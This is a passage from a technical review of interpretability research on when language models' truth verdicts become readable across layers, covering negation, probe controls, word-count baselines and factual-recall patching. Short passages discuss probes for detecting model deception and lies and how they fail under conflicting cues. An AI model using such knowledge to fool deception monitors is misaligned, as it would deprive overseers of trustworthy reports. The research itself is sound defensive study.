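The near-perfect score at layer 4 does not hold for statements that contain "not". Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each layer and tested it on negated ones at the same layer. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probe almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the same procedure gave good results.

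Two truth directions described by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the reversal. One is general, and the other flips its sign under negation. At layer 7, the sign-flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the sign-flipping direction's share was falling. This shift would produce the three stages Marks and Tegmark had plotted in LLaMA-2-13B.

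Layer 12 is also where Bürger and colleagues had studied Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction pattern as a stage in the computation rather than a lasting feature of how models represent truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier with 94% accuracy at layer 12 as evidence that models determine truth in their early to middle steps. That is a fair summary for simple facts, provided the classifier takes negation into account, but it doesn't hold for sums.

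Independent work on negation points to similar layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, a classifier reading the model's state at "amphibian" could tell almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. To find where this information matters, they blocked the last position from attending to the rest of the sentence, a few layers at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they blocked it around layer 14. Attention at that depth was already carrying the meaning of the whole negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The negation is therefore present at the noun by layer 4 but affects the answer about ten layers later. The task was to complete sentences rather than judge them, but layer 14 falls between the tie at layer 12 and the general direction's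 lead at layer 16.

At layer 4, then, the probe most likely picks up the close association between words that Marks and Tegmark suspected in early layers. The model has already settled the claim there by the weakest standard, which requires only that the verdict be decodable. If the signal must also survive negation, the model settles the claim somewhere around layers 12 to 16, or 38% to 50% of depth. This later range agrees with most of the evidence for a general middle-layer signal, and it makes the gap between facts and sums much smaller than it is when measured from layer 4. How much smaller is unclear, because the nine tasks include no negated equations such as "37 + 15 is not 52".

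### Recall that comes late and reasoning that doesn't

The idea that harder material needs deeper layers predates these experiments. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained probes on nine models and nine datasets. Probes on city statements again became accurate at early layers and approached perfect accuracy. Probes on Counterfact, another set of factual statements, needed deeper layers and never reached the same accuracy. Both datasets test recall, so the difference may be due to familiarity. On average, three chat models judged 92% of the city statements correctly, but only 71% of those in Counterfact. The claim that retrieval is early may therefore apply only to facts as well known as the locations of cities. Reasoning wasn't reliably late in this study either. On two reasoning tasks, including one that involved tracking coin flips, probe accuracy tended to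 peak in the middle layers and then decline.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions before the model answered. On two sets of science and biomedical questions, the probes' accuracy rose through the middle and late layers. On a logic set and a mathematics set, it stayed close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common option in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on these two sets began to rise at about layer 20, reaching 46% on logic questions. The two groups of questions had used different prompts, but the gap between them remained when the researchers swapped the prompts.

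This result supports the contrast between recall and reasoning but doesn't place recall near layer 4. Choosing among four options probably takes more layers than noticing that two words belong together. Wang and colleagues also warn that wrong options in reasoning questions are often near misses. The same concern applies to the nine tasks, where a false equation is never off by more than 10, while a false city statement can place the city in a country on another continent. Some of the delay for sums could come from the false statements being so close to the truth.

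Difficulty alone does not determine the best layer either. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) compared probes across layers on two related sets of science questions. The best probe for the harder set was about 15 layers from the end, slightly earlier than the best probe for the easier set, which was about 13 layers from the end.

### What happens when the prompt asks for a judgement

All the layer curves described so far come from bare statements. Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, reading the state at the final colon. They also tried three other wordings of the question. The truth directions for the four wordings were very similar to one another but had little in common with the directions for bare statements.

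Ying and colleagues showed that two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still detect the same thing. Here, however, probes trained on bare equations also lost much of their accuracy on the question prompts at the layers where the arithmetic signal first appears, and less in later layers. For simple and negated city facts, accuracy dipped at only a few layers. The question also delayed the signal for equations and counts, but had almost no effect on simple facts.

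Including the question also helped in the Llama models. Probes trained on equations then worked almost perfectly on the city facts in F0 to F2, which they had not done without it. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting statements. Probes in both families transferred little to the harder counting tasks.

Poulis and colleagues tested whether any extra words would have the same effect. Putting "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." before the statement moved the directions less and did not improve transfer. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Leaving out "Answer" removed most of the effect on the directions, even though the question remained.

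This last control suggests that transfer may have improved because the probe was predicting the model's answer. After "Answer:", the model is about to output something like yes or no, whether the statement concerns a city or a sum, so a direction that works for both could represent that reply instead of truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) varied the kind of instruction and found similar internal states under truthful and neutral instructions, but a shift in the early-to-middle layers when the instruction called for deception. All its conditions involved a True or False reply, so the request for a verdict may itself change the directions in the experiments with bare statements.

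### Transfer from easy claims to hard ones

Probes trained on easy claims don't work well on hard ones, even within one subject. A probe trained on simple city facts transfers to negated and two-fact statements in later layers but does much worse on counts. A probe trained on two-city counts scores about 0.6 on five-city counts, while one trained on five-city counts scores about 0.8. The decline is similar in arithmetic, where a probe trained on claims with two operations scores about 0.65 on claims with three.

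The gap between 1.0 and 0.8 measures how much information about the verdict even a probe trained on the five-city counts misses. The two-city probe's score drops further, to 0.6, because it uses the wrong direction in the model's activations. This is expected if it learned to detect that both cities are in the stated country, which doesn't help determine whether exactly two of five are.

Bao and colleagues found that truth probes transferred well to logical variations of simple statements but less well to broad question sets such as MMLU and TriviaQA. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains this result. The broad question sets may require more intermediate steps. However, trivia questions are hard mostly because the facts are obscure, and the late signal for Counterfact suggests that obscurity alone can have the same effect as extra steps. No experiment has yet varied familiarity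 and the number of steps separately. Ying and colleagues found that some truth directions are general and others specialised, but they varied the kind of truth across tasks of similar difficulty, so their finding is compatible with difficulty limiting transfer.

### Length, position and model size

Harder statements in these tasks are mostly longer. Length alone could delay the signal, because the final position has to gather information from more words. Two results suggest that length is not the main explanation. The signal comes late for the short statement "37 + 15 = 52." but early for the longer two-fact statements in F2. In the counting experiment, each step added one city, but only the step from two to three caused a large drop. Length may still contribute to the decline from one operation to three.

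Differences in format between tasks could also affect the layer at which a probe's score rises. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly at 80% of the model's depth, purely because each kind came in its own format. Format can't explain a high score on any of the nine tasks, because the true and false statements within each task share a format.

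Reading only the final position is a more serious limitation, because a model may keep a count at another position. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested this in larger open models by replacing the states over the last eight to twelve items of a sequence with states from another sequence, usually from layer 8 upwards, without changing the text. The model then continued counting from the other sequence's number in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. The running count was therefore available over the items at least some of the time. Because the replacement covered all the layers from 8 up, it doesn't show that the count was complete at layer 8. It does mean that a late signal over the full stop could partly reflect the time the model takes to fetch a count from another position.

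The models were also small by current standards. Jin and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to reach their best accuracy at a smaller fraction of depth, so the layer numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model probably don't apply to a much larger one. The contrast between easy and hard might survive in another form. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MMLU questions, probes could read the model's eventual answer from layer 20 onwards, even while the question was still being presented. On a harder set of science questions, the same layers carried the information, but it was weaker and built up more gradually. A model that can write down intermediate results doesn't have to fit all the work into one forward pass, so difficulty may cost it more tokens without pushing the verdict to a later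 layer. (How far a single pass can carry a chain of steps, and whether the steps follow the order of the layers, is a question with its own evidence.)

### What the missing answers leave open

Poulis and colleagues labelled each statement by whether it was actually true and did not check whether the models could tell. This hardly matters for statements about well-known cities, but it matters a great deal for equations with three operations, because an 8-billion-parameter model may often be unable to check them in a single pass. A low AUROC would then mean that the model had not worked out whether the equations were true, and would not show how models encode truth when they do work it out.

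Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the four models, made mistakes even on single additions in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues. It judged about 88% of the test pairs correctly, with large differences between wordings, on problems that added two single-digit numbers. The sums in the nine tasks use numbers up to 99 and include multiplication and division.

Poulis and colleagues recommend that future work examine the models' performance alongside the probes. The most direct way to do this would be to redraw the layer curves using only statements that the model correctly classifies as true or false. If the signal for two- and three-operation equations then became strong but still appeared only in late layers, the delay would reflect the time needed to compute an answer. If the signal stayed weak, the model would have to be representing the answer in a form, or at a position, that a linear probe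 on the full stop can't detect.

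## The view that early signals reflect wording and not a verdict

A sceptic can accept that probes score well at early layers and still deny that the model has assessed anything by then. A probe only has to predict the labels, and the words of a claim or question can be enough for that. Suppose a model answers most questions about film directors wrongly and most questions about capital cities correctly. A probe that merely detects the word "director" will then seem to detect errors. On this view, a signal at layer 2 or layer 4 shows only that information about the words has reached the position where the probe reads, and any assessment the model makes comes later.

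### How a first-layer probe can work from words alone

The vector at the last token starts out as the embedding of that token, which contains nothing about the rest of the text. Attention in the first layer then adds a weighted mixture of all the tokens' embeddings. For one attention head, and leaving out the rescaling steps, it adds

a₁·V·e₁ + a₂·V·e₂ + … + aₙ·V·eₙ

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i, V is a fixed matrix and aᵢ is the attention paid to that token. A linear probe with weights w gives this mixture the score

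a₁·(w·V·e₁) + a₂·(w·V·e₂) + … + aₙ·(w·V·eₙ)

The probe adds up a separate score for each token. A classifier that only counts words, with no language model, computes nearly the same sum. The match isn't exact because the first layer's MLP can also detect simple combinations of words. Word-counting classifiers usually use TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a factor that is larger for rarer words.

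This argument doesn't explain the early scores on city statements. If each city and country appears as often in true statements as in false ones, no single word predicts the label, and a word-count classifier can do no better than chance. The sceptic must then argue that early layers register how closely words are associated, as Marks and Tegmark suspected. That would fit the inverted scores that early probes give to negated statements. (The N400, an early brain response in human readers, is hard to interpret for the same reason.) In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that a model goes through much the same internal process when it produces a falsehood from a learned association as when it recalls a fact. Its internal states would then mainly reflect recall, whether or not the result is true.

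### Retrieval and reasoning at 21 depths

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared probes with a word-count classifier across five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three question sets tested recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA's deliberately difficult factual questions. The other three tested reasoning: GSM8K's grade-school word problems, and the easy and hard levels of MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions.

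Ghosh and colleagues labelled questions by how consistently the model answered them, not by whether its answers were true. For each question, they had the model generate ten answers and calculated their semantic entropy, which is higher the more the answers differ in meaning. They labelled questions above the median "inconsistent" and the others "consistent", so a question counts as consistent even if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. The probe read the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. Its onset therefore shows when that state predicts disagreement among later answers, not when the model has settled whether its answer is right.

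The team preregistered a test with probes at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of depth, and defined the onset as the first of these depths with an AUROC of at least 0.65. The onset came an average of 13.6 percentage points later for reasoning than for retrieval (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 27.3), which narrowly met the registered criterion. The onsets took only three values, and an exact permutation test gave p = 0.052. This test checks how often randomly regrouping the results would produce a gap this large. Without two GSM8K results at 75%, the gap fell to 6.1 points.

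Ghosh and colleagues then probed the same material at 21 depths, 5 percentage points apart. This time they required an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two neighbouring depths to count an onset. In the 24 combinations that passed the validity checks, the mean onset was 6.8% of depth for retrieval and 28.1% for reasoning. The gap of 21.3 percentage points had a confidence interval from 9.7 to 33.1, and the permutation test gave p = 0.004. This result is much clearer, but the team designed the follow-up after seeing the first outcome.

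| Question set | Onsets (% of depth) | AUROC of word-count classifier | Onset probe scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular | 5, 5, 5 | 0.79–0.88 | 0 of 3 |
| PopQA, obscure | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.79–0.89 | 1 of 4 |
| SimpleQA | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 0.67–0.80 | 1 of 4 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0.50–0.63 | 4 of 4 |
| MATH, easy | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 0.59–0.72 | 3 of 5 |
| MATH, hard | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 0.65–0.74 | 2 of 4, one tie |

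GSM8K accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the gap is 12.6 points, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.3. The hard MATH questions had onsets nearly as early as the factual ones, but one would expect them to be later if onset depended on how much computation a question needs. One of those four results should not count, because its probe was assessed on only 16 questions.

The word-count classifier had only the text of the questions, yet it scored higher than the onset probe in 9 of the 11 retrieval combinations. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the early onsets are not evidence that the model has computed anything about recall by 5% of depth. They have not confirmed what causes the early onsets on MATH, but the word-count scores suggest that wording could be the cause. In all 14 combinations with an onset at 5%, the word-count classifier scored above 0.65, the threshold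 that defines an onset. In the six combinations where it scored below 0.65, the onset never came before 15% and averaged 43%. A first-layer probe that only adds up word scores could cross the threshold in the first group but not in the second.

All six of those combinations involve reasoning, so words alone could have produced the onset in every retrieval result. The gap between retrieval and reasoning may therefore partly reflect how well each set's wording predicts its labels.

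Wording doesn't explain the whole signal, however. At its best layer, the probe beat the word-count classifier in all 11 retrieval combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13. Choosing the best of 21 depths on about a hundred questions exaggerates this advantage, but the result still suggests that later layers add something beyond word counts. For this debate, it would be better to define onset as the first layer where the probe reliably beats the word-count classifier.

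### Changing the wording

If a model judges a statement by its meaning, rewording the statement should not change the verdict. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They added typos or stray punctuation to statements, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered version. A lower score therefore means that the model's internal states for true and false statements have become harder to separate, not just that a probe trained on the original wording works poorly on unfamiliar text.

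To compare the changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. Typos, punctuation and odd word order lowered the score roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it more, even though it hardly changed perplexity. On MMLU, the decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it. The effect was largest in Llama-3.1-70B and almost absent in Gemma-3-4B.

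These results show that the truth signal depends on wording, but they provide little evidence about early layers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Haller and colleagues considered only layers in the second half of the stack. The signal therefore depends on wording even at depths where, on the middle-layer view, the verdict should be stable. They also chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones. If a model needs several extra layers to make sense of a misspelled word, its verdict may form later, and a probe at a fixed layer would make this delay look like a loss of the signal. Probing the altered statements at every layer would show whether the signal is lost or only delayed.

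### What a probe would have to show

Negation had no effect on Haller and colleagues' newly trained probes, but it can make a probe trained on other statements fail. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe on three late layers of LLaMA-30B. It classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Training on the affirmative versions of those statements, together with negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

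They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation two scores that add up to 1, while discouraging scores near 0.5. At the last layer, the probe met both conditions by detecting the negation. It gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and only 55% of its classifications were correct.

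Adding negations to the training data removes one such shortcut. Levinstein and Herrmann list others, including whether a statement is true and commonly believed, true and written in the style of Wikipedia, or accepted by scientists. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements these properties nearly always coincide with truth.

A probe's scores may be accurate without being the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions can be excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them or trade on them.

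A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets out four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means getting things right where the model should know the answer. Coherence means that rewording a claim leaves the verdict unchanged and negating it reverses the verdict. Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. Use means that the model draws on the representation to produce its output.

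By these standards, the signal at layer 4 is accurate on simple city statements but incoherent, because adding "not" doesn't reverse its verdict. A difference in timing between easy and hard claims doesn't by itself violate uniformity, because Herrmann and Levinstein allow the representation to be at different layers for different sentences, as long as researchers have a way to find the right layer. Testing for use requires an intervention. For example, if a model normally recommends an umbrella on a rainy day, pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make its advice worse.

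### Controls that could answer the sceptic

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and see whether it still scores above chance. Ghosh and colleagues did this 20 times as part of their validity checks. Shuffling shows how well a probe can do by fitting noise, but it also breaks any link between words and labels, so a probe that only counts words will easily pass this control.

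A probe on the embedding layer, at 0% of depth, checks for leaks. In a chat prompt, the last token is the same for every question, so its embedding can't predict anything. Ghosh and colleagues required an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 there and dropped one combination that reached 0.634. An earlier version of their software had accidentally recorded tokens from the answers. But this control doesn't detect the effect of wording, because information from the other words doesn't reach the last position until the first layer. A probe on the average embedding of all the tokens would be a stricter test, since that average includes the embedding of every word in the question before any layer has processed it.

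Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points. Barez and colleagues explain that if selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe detects the property or relies on something irrelevant. Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. In ELMo, an older language model, probes on two layers differed only slightly in accuracy at identifying parts of speech, but widely in selectivity.

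*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because their ideal solution is pure memorisation, which has little in common with a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the states and the probe, and it may vary with depth simply because some layers preserve the identity of words better than others.

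Researchers could also test whether a probe detects only wording by shuffling labels among questions with the same phrasing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control on probes trained to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly. To check that the probes didn't just detect how far the reasoning had progressed, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

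Word-only baselines test the sceptic's view more directly, and the result depends on the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, both of which have distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" reverse a word's usual meaning, it reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method based on internal states. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified which capabilities a request called for. On requests with misleading wording, they got 60% entirely right, compared with 39% for a word-count classifier. They had scored 94% on ordinary requests, so wording affected them too.

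A poor dataset can greatly distort the results of tests on detectors of hallucinations, meaning fluent but false output. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) points out that each prompt in the HaluEval dataset contains both the correct answer and a false one. A simple text comparison reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without reading any internal state. On HaluBench, where the text comparison performs at chance, two trained probes on upper layers still reached about 0.91. On a third dataset, RAGTruth, none of the 22 detection methods exceeded 0.57.

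The strictest approach uses data in which a suspected cue predicts the wrong label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for three cues: how likely the model is to give a response, whether the response agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether it follows instructions. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. All eight earlier truth and deception probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all of them after training on simple facts that included conflicts between truth and instructions. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the earlier training data had led the probes to detect something else.

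### Relevant context, irrelevant context and an intervention

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth directions respond to the right parts of the context. They placed premises before a hypothesis, for example a premise that December falls in New York's winter before a hypothesis about when the city has its shortest days. A probe at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B, trained on hypotheses without premises, gave an average score of 0.75 to hypotheses that the premises supported and 0.25 to those they contradicted. With the premises marked as incorrect, the averages moved closer together, to 0.61 and 0.39.

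Schouten and colleagues then replaced the premises with random characters or with premises that had no bearing on the hypothesis. They measured

error = |score after irrelevant text − score alone| / |score after relevant premise − score alone|

A probe whose score doesn't change when irrelevant text is added has an error of 0. If a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone, 0.75 after a relevant premise and 0.70 after random characters, the error is 0.8, because the random characters moved the score by 0.20 and the premise moved it by 0.25. For the layer 14 probe, the average error was 0.89 with random characters and 0.85 with irrelevant premises. Training the probe with premises present lowered these errors to 0.43 and 0.56. The measure doesn't account for the direction of each change, so part of the error could be scatter that cancels out on average. Even so, the probe's score is far more sensitive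 to irrelevant text than a verdict should be.

A second dataset paired descriptions of pictures with claims, such as "Four children are playing in some water" with "The children are wet." At layer 13, a probe trained without descriptions scored supported claims higher when the text called the description incorrect (0.75) than when it called it correct (0.67). At layer 20, supported claims scored higher when the text called the description correct (0.65) than when it called it incorrect (0.57), as they should. The model may have responded mainly to related vocabulary at layer 13 and to what the text asserted by layer 20, but two layers are too few to establish when the change happened.

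The best reply to the sceptic is an intervention in the same work. Schouten and colleagues pushed the internal state of a premise towards false along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. Later hypotheses that the premise supported then scored up to about ten points lower, and hypotheses that it contradicted scored higher. Wording can't explain the difference, because the text stayed the same. Marks and Tegmark had shown that such a push changes the model's answer about the same statement. In this experiment, it also changed how the model judged another statement.

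The outcome was a probe's score, though, not the model's answer. Any damage to the premise might also have moved the scores for both kinds of hypothesis towards the middle. The choice of direction mattered, however, which counts against this explanation. A push along the direction found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than equally strong pushes along the other two directions. The intervention covered layers between 20% and 35% of depth, so it did not test the first fifth of the stack, which includes the near-perfect score for city facts at layer 4 and the onsets for factual questions at 5%.

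## The view that there is no single moment of decision

The views described so far place the verdict at different depths, but all assume that the model reaches it at one layer or within a narrow band of layers. Some researchers doubt this. They think a model builds up its assessment over many layers and at several token positions, so that information about the answer is available well before it controls the output. Information is available if researchers can read it from an internal state or copy it into another run. The model has committed to it at a given layer and position only if changing the state there changes the output.

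The most detailed evidence concerns factual recall, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of France is" rather than judging whether a claim is true.

### How a model recalls a fact in stages

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (owned by) to produce an attribute (Apple). The researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier words over a window of five or nine layers and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60% and had its largest effect in later layers than blocking the relation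 did. The last position therefore receives the relation first and the subject later.

By then, the subject's state has changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Joe Montana", the list in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, cancelling a run of early MLP updates cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

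In the last stage, attention in the upper layers selects the attribute that fits the relation. For 68% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the eventual answer as its top word. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was selecting it from many associations rather than just passing on a finished answer.

The relation alone can also push the output towards a type of answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) that respond to the relation and mostly ignore the subject. When a question asks for a country's capital, these heads raise the scores of many capitals, whatever the country, which helps explain why wrong capitals often rank just below the right one. In larger models, these heads may depend more on the subject.

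In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested whether a single layer stores each fact and recall happens there. They gave two models 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the state over the name by copying it from one layer into all higher ones, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still gave the right answer, in this example "German". On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

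They then checked which layers up to that point the model needed. For example, they fed the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8 and gave the skipped layers the states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it could do without those layers. The name usually had to pass through several layers, but 33% of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one. When the researchers continued the search to the last layer, they found a second working path in 80% of cases in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These backup paths ended much later, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use them in a normal run.

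The freezing test shows that later layers can produce "German" from the frozen state, but not that the state already contains "German", because an attention head in a later layer might supply the link from Merkel to the language. In about 30% of the cases where attention produced GPT-2's answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave the higher layers only the last state on the path and replaced all the earlier ones, Llama answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases, apparently because later positions had drawn on the name at several depths.

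### When the relation and the entity take control

Geva and colleagues showed the order of these stages but did not measure the distance between them. Agarwal measured that distance in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using activation patching at every second layer.

Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The official language of Japan is". Save the state over the final "is" in the Japan prompt and put it in place of the state at the same layer in the France prompt. Both positions hold the same word, so the patch doesn't swap one word for another. The answer shows what the copied state controls:

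| Output | What the copied state controls |
|---|---|
| Paris | Nothing yet |
| French | The relation, but not the country |
| Japanese | The whole answer |

In Llama-3-8B, outputs like "French", which is not the answer to either prompt, were most common when the patch was at layer 14. At that depth, the state over "is" already specifies a language but not which country's, and later layers get the country from the word "France", which is still in the prompt. Outputs like "Japanese" became more common from about layer 18 and peaked at layer 24.

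Agarwal also measured the two effects separately. Copying from "The official language of France is" tests the relation alone, and copying from "The capital of Japan is" tests the entity alone. At Agarwal's main threshold, a success rate of 0.4, the relation took control 10 to 16 layers before the entity:

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap (% of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 43% |
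| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 31% |

The order was the same at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, but at 0.5 the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, almost entirely because the relation onset moved to later layers. The entity onset hardly moved, and in Qwen2.5-3B it was layer 32 at all four thresholds. So the relation gains control gradually, while the entity gains it within a few layers. This last step looks quite like a moment of decision, although the build-up to it is gradual.

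Agarwal summarises the patching results as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". In early and middle layers, the entity could control the answer almost only from its own position. Replacing the state over "France" with the one over "Japan" in those layers changed the answer to the Japanese one in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final "is" worked in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the final word worked in 88% to 97% of cases and patching the country in 2% to 4%.

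The patches support the claim about routing but not the claim about knowledge, because an early patch over the country may only swap one word for the other before the model has looked up anything about either. The freezing test gives a better estimate of when the model has done enough of the lookup. Llama 3.1 8B needs 4.6 layers on average. If the same is true of the closely related Llama-3-8B, about 15 layers pass between the point where the state over the country becomes usable and the point where the last position controls the output.

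### From completing a fact to judging one

None of these prompts requires the model to judge whether a claim is true. To judge "The capital of France is Rome", a model may recall Paris and compare it with Rome, or it may only detect that France and Rome are weakly associated. It then has to produce a verdict at the last position instead of a city. The layer numbers and the order of relation and entity might not apply to that task.

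The distinction between availability and commitment still applies. A truth probe on the full stop can identify the layer where a verdict becomes readable there, but the verdict may not reach the position that produces the answer until many layers later. Marks and Tegmark found three separate places where patching changed the answer, which fits this pattern.

Bertolazzi and colleagues provide more direct evidence about judging. For their arithmetic word problems, they estimated how much each connection between model components affected the choice between "valid" and "invalid" at each token position. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the number being checked. A smaller group was in higher layers at the last token and mainly linked MLPs to the output. The other three models had the same two groups, so judging too seems to happen in stages at different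 positions.

A process in stages can still involve very few components. For errors in the final number of the word problem, 53 connections were enough to reproduce almost all of Qwen's preference for one verdict over the other. Across the models and problem templates, the circuits contained less than 0.1% of all connections. The method uses a linear approximation and can miss backup routes, so the real number may be larger. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the whole network contributes a little to every verdict.

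When a model writes something before its verdict, commitment also has a place on the token clock. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write five lines ending in a verdict. At each token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where the probabilities are those of continuing with either answer. A δ of 2 means 88% for "yes" against 12% for "no". They defined commitment as the first token where δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the preferred answer never changed. In this task and three variants, that point came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict.

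This is commitment to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the variant that asked which of two sums was larger, the model was correct 84% of the time, but its preference just before the verdict matched its answer every time. Eight wrong answers had been stable for about 19 tokens on average. Pushing the internal state changed δ without reliably changing the answer the model wrote, so even a stable preference did not fully control the answer. The experiment can't show how the preference develops across layers, because δ comes from the model's final output at each token.

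### Forcing right and wrong answers

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) tracks right and wrong answers through the layers of seven models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport. Each model processed each question alone, then with a right answer appended, then with a wrong one. Results for Qwen2 1.5B were unusable because the model splits many of the answers into several tokens, which leaves six models.

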